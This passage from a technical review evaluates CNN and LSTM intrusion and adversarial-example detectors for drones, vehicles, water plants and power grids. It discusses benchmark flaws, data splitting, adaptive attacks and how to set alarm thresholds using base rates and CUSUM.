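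Others want to retire SWaT. *Position* (2024), a critique of time-series anomaly research, calls it "flawed and unreliable" as a benchmark, citing the data-mining researcher Eamonn Keogh. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) lists an unrealistically high share of anomalies as a common fault of such datasets. Attacks take up about 12% of SWaT's attack recording.

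One attack lasted almost ten hours and makes up about two thirds of the total attack time. A detector that caught only this attack would have a recall of about 66% if recall were calculated over seconds rather than attacks. The LSTM-based detector of Inoue and others had a recall of 68%, even though it missed 23 attacks completely. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) therefore shortened the long attack to 550 seconds before comparing methods.

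The labels are also a problem because, according to *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021), they mark an attack from its launch, not from when the plant starts to behave differently. The first seconds of a slow attack look normal, but a detector that doesn't flag them is counted as missing them. In their follow-up, Kravchik and Shabtai found that normal behaviour also changed between the two recordings. They removed the signals that had changed most, but had to use the test recording to identify them.

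Many later papers also use a scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts an entire attack as detected if the detector flags a single second of it. A detector that flags 1% of all seconds at random has a 99% chance of flagging a 500-second attack at least once, so on SWaT it would get credit for almost every attack second and reach an F1 of about 0.96. Kravchik and Shabtai's rule is harder to satisfy by chance because the error has to stay high for at least 50 seconds.

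These labels do not affect the large difference in speed between the CNNs and the LSTM, but they do affect the differences in F1, so a small difference in F1 is weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

### Commands and telemetry on a real drone

Tufekci and Tunc (2026), in *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones*, tested CNN and LSTM detectors on a drone they built. Its flight controller exchanges MAVLink messages with a mission computer, which handles more demanding tasks. The detector runs on the mission computer and reads these messages along with the drone's current and previous state, such as taking off or landing. It should detect, for example, a landing command sent during take-off.

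The test flights covered one normal scenario and four attack scenarios, each flown ten times. The attacks spoofed the GPS signal with a radio transmitter, replayed recorded commands, injected false waypoints or flooded the link with traffic. Both detectors classify windows of messages as normal or as one of the four attacks. The LSTM has three layers of 50 units and reads 20 messages at a time. The CNN has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 128 units.

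| Network | Inference time per window | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | About 12 ms | 96.45% | 0.9302 | 0.9645 | 0.9470 |
| LSTM | Under 25 ms | 98.08% | 0.9620 | 0.9808 | 0.9713 |

The CNN is faster than the LSTM here, but it was slower in the 2022 drone experiment, where it had to process whole images. Tufekci and Tunc attribute the CNN's speed here to parallel computation, whereas the LSTM has to process its 20 messages in order.

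The paper is inconsistent about which computer produced these times. Its text says a Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, while the table's caption says a Raspberry Pi, which is slower at this kind of work. Another table gives the LSTM 20 to 25 ms on the Raspberry Pi and 8 to 12 ms on the Jetson Nano, so the LSTM's figure above almost certainly comes from the Raspberry Pi. If the CNN's figure does too, the CNN is about twice as fast as the LSTM, but if it comes from the Jetson Nano, the two networks are about equally fast.

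The LSTM detector used three and a half of the Raspberry Pi's four processor cores, which would leave little processing capacity for object detection or route planning on the same computer.

### Checking the drone detector's scores

The published scores allow a further check. The calculations here do not appear in the paper. For both networks, recall equals accuracy, which happens when the score for each class counts in proportion to the size of the class. Now take a detector that has learned nothing and always names the commonest class, which makes up a share p of the test windows. Its accuracy is p. For the commonest class its precision is p and its recall is 1, and for every other class both are 0. The weighted scores are then:

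precision = p²  and  F1 = 2p² / (1 + p)

Tufekci and Tunc also report an accuracy of 80.77% for an LSTM that was trained too briefly. The table compares the published scores with those of a detector that always gives the same answer and has the same accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy (p) | Published precision | p² | Published F1 | 2p² / (1 + p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 96.45% | 0.9302 | 0.9303 | 0.9470 | 0.9471 |
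| LSTM, trained too briefly | 80.77% | – | 0.6524 | 0.7218 | 0.7218 |
| LSTM, final version | 98.08% | 0.9620 | 0.9620 | 0.9713 | 0.9713 |

All three networks match to within rounding. This is unsurprising for the LSTM, which was trained only briefly and, according to Tufekci and Tunc, had not learned the patterns. The match means the CNN may have labelled every window "normal" and caught no attacks, despite its 96.45% accuracy.

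However, the most common class can't have three different shares in one test set. If the briefly trained LSTM always predicted that class, the class made up 80.77% of the windows, and the final LSTM must have classified some windows from other classes correctly to score higher. A very small test set would explain the final LSTM's scores. The two LSTM accuracies equal 42/52 and 51/52. If there were 52 windows, 42 of them from the most common class, a single error would give exactly the published precision and F1, provided that the network misclassified the only window of a rare class as the most common class. A third LSTM, trained with a higher learning rate, scored 100%. Tufekci and Tunc rejected it as overfitted, but on 52 windows it would have classified only one more window correctly than their chosen version.

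A test set of 52 windows cannot give an accuracy of 96.45%, which requires at least 141 windows. The CNN and the LSTM may therefore have been tested on different sets.

This evidence is not conclusive. The drone sent about 500,000 messages, and with a new window every five messages, a fifth of the data should have supplied some 20,000 test windows, not 52. Other patterns of error can also produce similar scores, such as a network that never recognises one rare attack. The paper has no confusion matrix, which would settle the matter by showing how often the detector mistakes each class for each other class. Until Tufekci and Tunc release one, the LSTM's lead of 1.6 percentage points is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

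Attaullah et al. (2026), in *RoboLSTM-IDS*, also report that an LSTM beats a CNN on drone data, with an accuracy of up to 99.62% across five datasets. Their LSTM has its own method for selecting input features and also beat a plain LSTM, so some of its lead over the CNN must come from the features or other design changes rather than from recurrence.

### Messages inside a car

The electronic units of a car exchange short messages over a shared cable, the controller area network (CAN bus). The bus cannot check who sent a message, so an intruder who controls one unit can imitate the others. A busy bus carries over 2,000 messages per second, which leaves a detector less than half a millisecond for each.

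Khandelwal and Shreejith (2026), in *Deep Defence on Wheels*, meet this limit with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. They also store the networks' weights with fewer bits. An LSTM checks each message for known attacks in 0.25 ms, with accuracy above 99.9%. A convolutional autoencoder trained only on normal traffic checks blocks of message identifiers for unfamiliar sequences. It takes 0.42 ms per block and is more than 99% accurate.

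The two networks do different jobs, so these figures don't show that the LSTM is better or faster. In this design, the LSTM reads the fields of a single message in order, and its memory doesn't extend from one message to the next. The convolutional network examines how traffic changes over time.

To stop a message before it is complete on a bus running at 1 megabit per second, a detector has about 37 microseconds between the last byte of data and the end of the message, according to *SecCAN* (2025). The LSTM of Khandelwal and Shreejith would take nearly seven times that long. *SecCAN* instead builds a small fully connected network into the bus controller and finishes in 36.5 microseconds. *ATHENA* (2025) uses its LSTM outside the time-critical part, to learn the normal interval between messages of each type. Simple rules based on those intervals then do the detecting.

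### Power grids and office networks

Two studies of power systems also report timings. One of them, *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity* (2026), lists 1.5 ms for a CNN and 4.1 ms for an LSTM on a GPU. On a CPU, the times are 18 and 26 ms, apparently for a batch of 100 samples. The CNN is therefore about 2.7 times as fast as the LSTM on the GPU but only 1.4 times as fast on the CPU, as one would expect if much of its advantage comes from parallel computation.

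The same study reports that its hybrid takes 8.2 ms on the ordinary processor, less than half the time of the CNN alone. It attributes this speed to convolution, which shortens the sequence the LSTM has to process. That explains why the hybrid is faster than the LSTM, but not why it is faster than the CNN, which has no LSTM layers, so the hybrid's timing needs independent confirmation.

In electrical substations, protection devices exchange messages that must arrive within 4 ms. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) measured times of 1.92 ms for an LSTM, 1.12 ms for a gated recurrent unit and 0.04 ms for a plain autoencoder, all on a desktop computer with a graphics card. The LSTM meets the limit on that computer but leaves little margin for slower equipment. The study did not include a CNN.

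The most carefully matched of these comparisons uses office-network traffic. *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* gave an LSTM and a 1D CNN the same 20-step windows and kept all traffic between any two endpoints in either the training data or the test data. The LSTM had the higher macro-F1, an average that counts every class equally (0.753 vs. 0.733). The CNN had the higher accuracy (99.69% vs. 99.64%) and was faster (0.09 ms vs. 0.13 ms). Since common classes dominate accuracy, the LSTM was probably better at detecting some of the rare attacks. In a separate test with a random split, the LSTM beat a random forest by only 0.007.

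Times from different studies are hard to compare because hardware can affect speed more than architecture does. *FedLiTeCAN* (2025) ran one small transformer for CAN messages on three machines and measured 0.018 ms on a GPU, 0.076 ms on a CPU and 0.608 ms on a Jetson Nano. That is a 34-fold range, while the CNNs and LSTMs above mostly differ by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The table therefore shows which model is faster only within each study.

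| Task | Input | More accurate | Faster | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water plant (Kravchik and Shabtai) | Readings from 51 sensors, pumps and valves | CNN over plain LSTM; hybrid best in some stages | CNN, about tenfold | Workstation with graphics card |
| Water plant, follow-up (Kravchik and Shabtai) | Selected signals from the same plant | PCA over CNN, by 0.008 in F1 | PCA, in training | – |
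| Drone commands (Tufekci and Tunc) | MAVLink messages and flight states | LSTM, by an unreliable 1.6 points | CNN, about twofold if on the same computer | Raspberry Pi or Jetson Nano |
| Car network (Khandelwal and Shreejith) | Single messages for the LSTM, blocks of identifiers for the CNN | No contest, different tasks | No contest, different tasks | FPGA |
| Office network (*Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*) | Windows of 20 steps | LSTM on macro-F1, CNN on accuracy | CNN, by a factor of 1.4 | – |

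## Choosing the attacks for training and testing

Small differences between a CNN and an LSTM can disappear when the test data change. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, tested five types of model on recordings of smart-grid equipment under attack. Shuffling the data before dividing it into training and test sets raised every model's score by more than the differences between the non-linear models' scores. An engineer therefore has to decide how to collect, attack and divide the data before comparing networks.

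### Clean and attacked twins

A learned detector is usually trained on pairs of inputs, each consisting of a clean input and an attacked copy. An engineer records the protected model's inputs during normal operation, runs an attack program on each one, and computes the signal the detector uses, such as SHAP values, for both versions. Metzen and colleagues did this with photographs, and the drone team did it with depth images.

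Both twins show the same pillar from the same distance, so a model can't infer the label from the scene. When clean and attacked data come from different sessions, a model could score well by recognising the session. The smart-grid data, for example, contain a separate recording for each type of attack, which Hoque and colleagues list as a threat to the validity of their results.

Twins made from normal flights don't show what happens after an attack has pushed the machine off course, and the Mars lander's detectors lost accuracy in those conditions. The training data should therefore include some flights in which the attack actually changes the commands. A detector that reads ten steps at a time also needs windows with only one or two attacked steps, because an attack can begin anywhere in a window.

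### Errors that inflate the score

As with the spacecraft images, a random split of consecutive frames puts near-copies of the training data into the test set. Overlapping windows make this worse. Neighbouring windows of T steps that start s steps apart share T − s steps, so ten-step windows that advance by one step share nine. *ST-GAT* (2026) describes a network intrusion detector whose 20-step windows start 20 steps apart, so no step appears in two windows.

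According to *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial plants, a careless split between training and test data inflates test scores more when the window is longer and neighbouring readings are more similar. Such a split could therefore favour an LSTM with a long window over a CNN with a short one.

Testing on later data gives a more realistic score. When Hoque and colleagues repeatedly trained their random forest on earlier data and tested it on later data, its macro-F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.88, with a spread of 0.06. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) reports a similar test of a 1D CNN for network traffic. The CNN's detection rate fell from 99.9% to 96.2%, and its false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6%.

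A detector trained only on strong attacks is likely to miss weaker ones, because its training data contain nothing between clean inputs and obvious tampering. Training only on weak attacks can also fail, as it did when Metzen and colleagues used a weak form of BIM. It is safer to train on a range of strengths and report the results for each one separately.

Including attacks that don't change the protected model's decision also distorts the detection rate. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the 61% of drone attacks that substantially changed the drone's course, and 40% of the rest. Its overall detection rate is 74%, even though it misses only 5% of the attacks that substantially changed the course. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) counts only attacks that produced the intended wrong answer, with 1,000 in each test, and reports that 96.4% to nearly 100% of attempts succeeded.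 Readers need that success rate to tell whether a high detection rate came from a good detector or a weak attack program.

Clean samples can also bias the detector. Networks are often unusually confident on inputs they were trained on, so if all the clean samples come from the protected model's training data, the detector may learn to treat that confidence as normal and raise false alarms on new flights. The drone CNN has this risk because its samples came from the policy's training.

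### Splitting by whole flight

Dividing the data by flight, drive or production run prevents most of these errors:

1. Finish training the policy, then record new flights with varied routes, lighting and starting points.
2. Assign each flight as a whole to training, calibration or testing. With 100 flights, the split might be 60, 20 and 20.
3. Make the attacked twins and cut the windows only after this, so that twins and overlapping windows stay in the same set.
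4. Use only the training flights to set the scaling, select features and choose reference inputs for SHAP values.
5. Choose the network's settings and the alarm threshold on the calibration flights, and use the test flights once, at the end.
6. Repeat the procedure with a different assignment of flights to see how much the score varies.

*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the same idea to network traffic, keeping each recording file entirely in training or testing and using three random assignments of files. It also runs a conventional random split to measure how much that split inflates the results. A detector intended for new sites should be tested on sites that are absent from its training data.

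### Attacks absent from training

Some recent image detectors work well on attacks that resemble the ones they trained on. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 99.80% on other gradient attacks after training on FGSM alone. Its detector's macro-F1 on TIPIM, whose changes the paper likens to physical ones, was 84% after training on FGSM and 89% after BIM. The best detector in *FeatureLens* (2025) averaged 95.2% accuracy over 16 pairings of different training and test attacks. These results are far better than the 51% to 60% that Karkar and colleagues measured for an older image-only detector.

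*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained its detector on two gradient attacks and tested it on four others. The detector was 93.5% to 97.5% accurate, while one competing detector caught as few as 15% of attacks. If half of the test inputs were clean, the published accuracy and detection rates imply false alarm rates of 5% to 11%.

The same paper also tested the detectors on a different protected model. Its own detector was still 87% to 95% accurate, but another rival's detection rate fell from 51–90% to 10–37%. Engineers should therefore retest a detector whenever they update the policy.

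*NeuroTrace* (2026) points out that training on a mixture of attacks and then testing on each of them doesn't show whether a detector can catch new attacks. Zaro ran a stricter test on six families of network attacks, leaving each family out of training in turn and then testing on it. All the detectors had a target false alarm rate of 1%. The table also gives the lowest detection rate when the attacker modified familiar attacks within a moderate limit.

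| Detector | Familiar attacks | Modified familiar attacks | Families absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| Boosted trees | 100% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| 1D CNN | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The 1D CNN caught every flood attack launched from many computers at once, probably because its training data included floods from single computers. It caught none of the password-guessing attacks. The results also depended on chance, as the transformer caught 88% of unfamiliar botnet traffic after one training run and none after the other four. The boosted trees caught only 10% of unfamiliar port scans, despite an AUC of 0.949 on them.

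Network intrusions differ from one another more than BIM differs from FGSM, so these percentages don't predict how well an image detector would perform. They do show that a detector that resists modified versions of known attacks still needs to be tested on new attacks.

### The adaptive attacker

A detector can catch thousands of FGSM images and still miss many adversarial inputs that FGSM never generates. An adaptive attacker searches for those inputs, so only an adaptive test estimates the detector's worst-case performance. Early learned detectors with near-perfect scores on fixed attacks failed adaptive tests.

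Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested four common detection methods and their own verifier by attacking each one directly. The verifier, a second classifier trained on attacks designed to evade it, raises an alarm when it assigns a low score to the first classifier's answer. The table shows detection rates on three image datasets at a false alarm rate of 5%. The attacks in the first five rows limit the change to each pixel, and those in the last row limit the total change.

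| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| Energy, a score from all the classifier's outputs | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.07% |
| Distance from typical activations | 0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Simple classifier on hidden activations | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Verifier | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Verifier, limit on the total change | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |

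The verifier is clearly better than the others but still misses more than half of the attacks that limit the change per pixel. On two of the datasets, it is almost useless against attacks that limit the total change instead. Its advantage comes mainly from adaptive training. Without this training, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01, meaning it nearly always scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones.

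An attacker may not need full knowledge of a detector to weaken it. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on detectors for car networks. Performance fell by up to 60% when the attacker knew everything about the detector, by up to 39% when the attacker had only its training data, and by up to 43% when the attacker had only data from a similar source. Keeping the detector's design secret helps, but not enough to justify skipping the adaptive test.

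The same weakness affects recurrent detectors on drones. In *Ensemble Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System for Aerial Base Stations*, Richeson, Aboelmagd and colleagues used data from a small real drone, and BIM cut their LSTM's accuracy from 98.4% to about 76%. A combined transformer and LSTM, trained only on normal flights, started lower, at 94.5%, but lost about three percentage points on average across three attacks. The data came from only ten normal and ten attacked recordings.

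### What retraining recovers and what it forgets

Adding successful attacks to the training data can restore a detector's recall, but an attacker can then adapt to the retrained detector. Longari and colleagues describe work by Li and others in which FGSM and BIM cut an LSTM's recall on in-car network traffic to as little as 2%, and retraining brought it back to nearly 98%.

*Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection* (Aslami, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers several rounds of this contest between attacker and detector on a simulated power grid with ten connection points. An LSTM predicts the grid's next state. Every 0.06 seconds, a classifier compares the predictions with the actual states and identifies the point under attack, if any. Its accuracy was 71.6% on the original attacks. Against an adversary trained on the detector, accuracy fell to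 3.61%, below the 9% expected from random guessing among the 11 possible answers. The table shows the effect of retraining.

| Detector | Original attacks | First adversary | New adversary, trained against five earlier detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.6% | 3.61% | 15.66% |
| Retrained on the first adversary | 23.6% | 56.62% | 6.02% |
| After four rounds of retraining | 13.61% | 19.2% | 1.2% |
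| Trained on all the attacks together | 75.42% | 98.79% | 21.68% |

Retraining recovered 56.62% accuracy against the first adversary, but accuracy on the original attacks dropped to 23.6%. This is called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples overwrites what the network learned from old ones. Joint training on a mixture of 80% original attacks and 20% attacks from four adversaries solved the problem.

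The joint detector still reached only 21.68% against the new adversary, which had not trained against it. An adversary trained against the detector might lower that figure further. Aslami and colleagues attribute the 98.79% largely to a lack of variety in the attacks, which made much of the test data similar to the training data. They also started every simulation from the same condition.

Nearly all the percentages for the trained adversaries correspond to whole numbers out of 83, the number of checks in one five-second simulation. For example, 3.61% is 3 out of 83. Each figure therefore probably comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little, but the fall from 71.6% is far too large to be chance.

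### Detection and classification are closely linked

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason to doubt very high scores. He calls a detector robust at distance ε for an input x if it accepts and correctly labels x and, for every altered version within ε, either raises an alarm or gives the correct label. He proves that anyone with such a detector could build a classifier robust at ε/2.

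Suppose the detector is robust to changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, and an attacker changes an image by up to 4. The classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the altered image and uses the label if there is no alarm.
2. If there is an alarm, it searches all images within 4 levels of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts.
3. It uses the label of the image it finds.

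The search always succeeds, because the original image is within 4 levels of the input and the detector accepts it. Any image found is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original. At that distance, the detector never accepts a wrong label, so the answer is correct. The classifier is inefficient because the search would take far too long on a real network.

The proof lets us compare detectors with robust classifiers, which researchers have tested more thoroughly. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is 95% accurate, and a detector is reported to miss 1% of attacks at 8 levels and flag 1% of clean images. Their errors add up to at most 7%, so together they have a robust accuracy of at least 93% at 8 levels, and the inefficient classifier would reach at least 93% at 4 levels. The best real classifier at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for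 12 implied a classifier far better than any known one. Most of those claims were based on tests with fixed attacks.

This doesn't prove that the 12 claims are false, because a slow search might make classifiers more robust than current methods do. However, Tramèr cites evidence that the limit is training data rather than computing power. By the same calculation, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier implies a robust accuracy of only about 30% at 4 levels on CIFAR-10, so its modest result is believable.

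The theorem is about classifiers, but the argument seems to apply to a steering policy too if "right label" is replaced with "a command within a set tolerance of the correct one". If so, a detection rate near 100% against adaptive attacks on a drone would imply that there is a policy, possibly a very slow one, that steers almost correctly under attacks half as strong.

### Do physical limits make detection easier?

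One reply is that the theorem lets the attacker make any change within ε, while a real attacker may only be able to put a sticker on a wall or send valid messages. Tramèr notes that his proof doesn't cover patches, because the size of a patch doesn't behave like a distance. *SpaNN* (2025) supports this reply for a patch detector. When its adaptive attacker tried harder to avoid detection, the attack's effectiveness fell faster than the detection rate. In the car-network tests, attackers without full knowledge sometimes made their messages easier to detect.

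Zaro's tree-based detectors also performed well against an attacker who could change only 42 of the 82 traffic features. An exact search of the allowed changes confirmed detection rates of at least 99.8% at the moderate limit. Zaro suggests, but did not check, that the trees rely on features the attacker can't change.

Other evidence goes against the reply. Most of Zaro's modified traffic was internally inconsistent (for example, the data rate didn't match the amount of data and the duration), but correcting this did not systematically weaken the attacks. Hoque and colleagues found the same pattern of weakness when they required attacks on a simulated grid to obey its physics. In the grid-control study, the adversary could alter only one setting at a time, to one of three values, but still cut accuracy to 3.61%. For the spacecraft, projecting the perturbation onto a real mock-up made detection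 worse.

Physical limits therefore seem to help when the detector reads something the attacker can't control, or when hiding the attack also weakens it. They can't be assumed to make detection easier in general, and an engineer who relies on a physical limit should build it into the adaptive test.

### A minimum test plan

1. Split the data by whole flight, and set the false alarm rate on calibration flights before testing.
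2. Include clean flights with ordinary sensor noise, blur and changes of lighting, and report false alarms on them separately.
3. Test at least three attack strengths, including the weakest one that noticeably changes the commands.
4. Report detection rates for all attacks and for those that changed the decision, along with the share of attempts that did so.
5. Leave each type of attack out of training in turn and test on it, including at least one that doesn't use gradients.
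6. Have people who didn't build the detector attack it and the policy together, with full knowledge of both and the physical limits of the expected attacker. Report how often they cause harm without an alarm.
7. After any retraining, repeat every earlier test and run a new adaptive test against the new detector.
8. Run attacks during complete flights, because the machine's later inputs depend on its earlier commands. Attacks meant to slow the system down need a separate timing test.
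9. Put the CNN, the LSTM and a simple baseline through the same tests, with several training runs each, and publish the result of every run.

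## Setting the alarm threshold

An engineer has to decide how high a detector's score must be to raise an alarm. A threshold like the 0.5 used by Hickling and colleagues can work well on a test set in which half the inputs are adversarial, but produce far more false alarms than true ones in flight.

### Rare attacks

A hypothetical detector that flags 91% of attacked steps and 9% of clean steps is 91% accurate on a test set in which half the steps are attacked. The drone LSTM has about the same accuracy, but Hickling and colleagues do not publish how many of its errors are misses and how many are false alarms.

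Now suppose that an attacker alters one step in 1,000. Out of 100,000 steps, 100 are attacked and 99,900 are clean. The detector flags 91 of the attacked steps and 8,991 of the clean ones, so only 1% of its alarms are real. For an attack share p, a detection rate D and a false alarm rate F:

share of alarms that are real = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Accuracy hides this problem. The detector is still 91% accurate in operation, while one that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

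An attack rate of one step in 1,000 is also high. At 20 decisions per second, it means 72 attacked steps per hour, or about 14 attacks of five steps each. If a drone faces one such attack in an hour of flight, only 0.07% of the alarms are real. In a milder example from the University of Texas at Austin lecture notes *Intrusion Detection*, 1% of traffic is malicious and the detector is right 90% of the time, but about 92% of its alarms are false.

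Axelsson made this argument well known in computer security with *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small office network with 100,000 events per day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be correct. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, but raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%. For rare attacks, the false alarm rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate.

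Axelsson cites research on power stations, mills and ships which suggests that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. He also mentions old advice to burglars to break in during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

A drone that reacts automatically to every alarm has a different problem. If the program stops the drone at the first alarm, a clean flight of 50 steps succeeds only if all 50 steps pass. If each step has a 0.91 chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 pass is 0.91⁵⁰, or 0.9%. At 20 decisions per second, 50 steps last 2.5 seconds, so this detector would end almost every flight within that time, even without an attacker.

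### From a tolerable rate to a test

A better starting point is the number of false alarms the operator can accept. At 20 decisions per second, one false alarm per hour is one in 72,000 clean steps, or about 1.4 in 100,000. The example detector's false alarm rate is about 6,500 times as high.

Showing that a detector meets this target takes a lot of clean data. If its true false alarm rate is F, it gets through n independent clean steps without an alarm with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of steps needed for 95% confidence:

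n ≈ 3 / F

For one false alarm per hour, n is about 216,000 steps, or three hours of flight without a false alarm. If one false alarm does occur, the test has to run to about 340,000 steps to support the same claim. A run of 1,000 clean steps without an alarm, the number in the drone test, only shows that the rate is below about 0.3%, or 216 false alarms per hour.

The steps of a single flight are not independent, so an engineer should spread the three hours over many flights. An engineer who flew the same course in the same light for three hours would learn little about how the detector behaves in rain, in low sun or near an unfamiliar building.

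### The ROC curve

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more attacks. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The AUC is the area under this curve, while a published accuracy corresponds to only one point on it.

The table shows points on such a curve for the example detector. It assumes that the scores for clean and attacked steps form two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives 91% detection and 9% false alarms. The last column again assumes one attacked step in 1,000.

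| False alarm rate | Clean steps flagged per hour | Detection rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 6,480 | 91% | 1% |
| 1% | 720 | 64% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 72 | 34% | 25% |
| 0.01% | 7 | 15% | 60% |
| 0.0014% | 1 | 7% | 83% |

This detector has an AUC of 0.97, but at one false alarm per hour it catches only 7% of attacked steps. The AUC averages over all false alarm rates, almost all of which would be too high for a drone. Real scores rarely follow a bell curve, so engineers have to measure the ROC curve on their own detector. Plotting the false alarm rate on a logarithmic axis helps, because a linear axis compresses the useful part of the curve against the left edge.

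*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) compares detectors at the same false alarm rate. In such comparisons, the rate should be close to the one needed in operation. Researchers often use 1% or 5%, which would mean 720 or 3,600 flagged clean steps per hour on this drone. Two ROC curves can cross, so the detector that performs better at 5% may perform worse at 0.0014%.

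### Waiting for several flags

No threshold on single steps makes the example detector usable, but an attack usually lasts several steps, so the alarm can depend on more than one. One simple rule is to raise the alarm only after three flagged steps in a row. If errors are independent, the probability that three steps in a row are all flagged is 0.09³, or 0.07%, when the steps are clean and 0.91³, or 75%, when they are attacked. The rule delays the alarm by at least two steps, or 0.1 seconds.

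With this rule, about 97% of clean 50-step flights would finish without an alarm, up from 0.9%. The rule detects 89% of five-step attacks, since a run of three can start at any of the first three steps.

A k-of-n rule is less strict, raising an alarm when at least k of the last n steps are flagged. The table compares several rules on the example detector, again assuming independent errors. Each unbroken period of alarm counts as one alarm.

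| Rule | False alarms per hour | Five-step attacks detected | Usual earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged step | 5,900 | Over 99.9% | 1st attacked step |
| 3 of 5 | 240 | 99% | 3rd |
| 3 in a row | 48 | 89% | 3rd |
| 4 of 5 | 16 | 93% | 4th |
| 5 in a row | 0.4 | 62% | 5th |

The 4-of-5 rule has fewer false alarms than three in a row and detects more attacks, but takes one step longer. Only five in a row meets the target of one false alarm per hour, but its alarm comes when the attack is already ending. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) describes the same trade-off for detection thresholds in general, where a lower threshold shortens the delay but raises the false alarm rate.

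These figures are too optimistic if errors come in groups, as they probably do. A patch of glare that causes a false flag at one step is still there 0.05 seconds later. Suppose that after one false flag, the chance of another at the next step is 60% instead of 9%. The probability of three in a row is then 0.09 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 3.2%, which is 44 times the earlier figure. The drone LSTM is especially prone to this because one odd reading stays in its window for ten decisions.

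Misses also cluster. A detector that misses a certain attack in a certain scene at one step is likely to miss it at the next, so five steps are not five independent chances to detect it. Engineers should therefore run the complete rule on recorded flights and count the alarms instead of multiplying single-step rates.

### The cumulative sum test

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test adds up evidence without a fixed window. Murguia and Ruths define it with a running total S, which starts at zero:

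S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + z_k − b)

Here z_k is the score at step k, and b is a constant bias. The total S rises when the score is above b and falls when it is below b. When S exceeds a threshold τ, the test raises an alarm and resets S to zero. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) calls this test an adaptive window, suited to small but persistent attacks.

The bias has to be larger than the average clean score. Otherwise S drifts upward during normal operation and eventually crosses any threshold. But a bias far above the average can make the detector miss a weak attack.

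For the example detector, z is 1 for a flagged step and 0 for any other. The clean average of z is 0.09, so b = 0.5 leaves a wide margin. With τ just below 2.5, the alarm comes when S reaches 2.5. If the flags are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, then S takes the values 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and the alarm comes at the seventh step. A rule that requires five flags in a row would not have raised an alarm by then.

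If errors are independent, CUSUM gives about one false alarm every two hours, similar to the five-in-a-row rule. Both detect 62% of five-step attacks. For ten-step attacks, CUSUM detects 98% and the five-in-a-row rule detects 90%, because a missed step sets CUSUM back by only two steps but resets the other rule's count to zero. CUSUM can also use the detector's raw scores instead of flags, so that a score of 0.99 counts for more than one of 0.51.

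CUSUM also limits an attacker who knows the threshold and stays below it. Murguia and Ruths study such zero-alarm attacks on systems that predict each sensor reading. Their score for one sensor is the squared prediction error divided by its normal variance. With Gaussian noise and one false alarm in 72,000 steps, a test on single readings needs a threshold of about 18.9. An attacker with full knowledge of the system could therefore keep a reading 4.3 standard deviations from its predicted value indefinitely. CUSUM with b = 2 would eventually raise an alarm if the average score stayed above 2, so the attacker could sustain an error of at most about 1.4 standard deviations.

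*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) ran the test outside simulation, on a drone and an autonomous car. *MARS* (Meng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combined it with a sliding window and tested it on real drones in flight. The MARS detector compares the motion sensors' readings with estimates based on rotor speed, position and heading. When the alarm goes off, the drone switches to a control mode that ignores the motion sensors.

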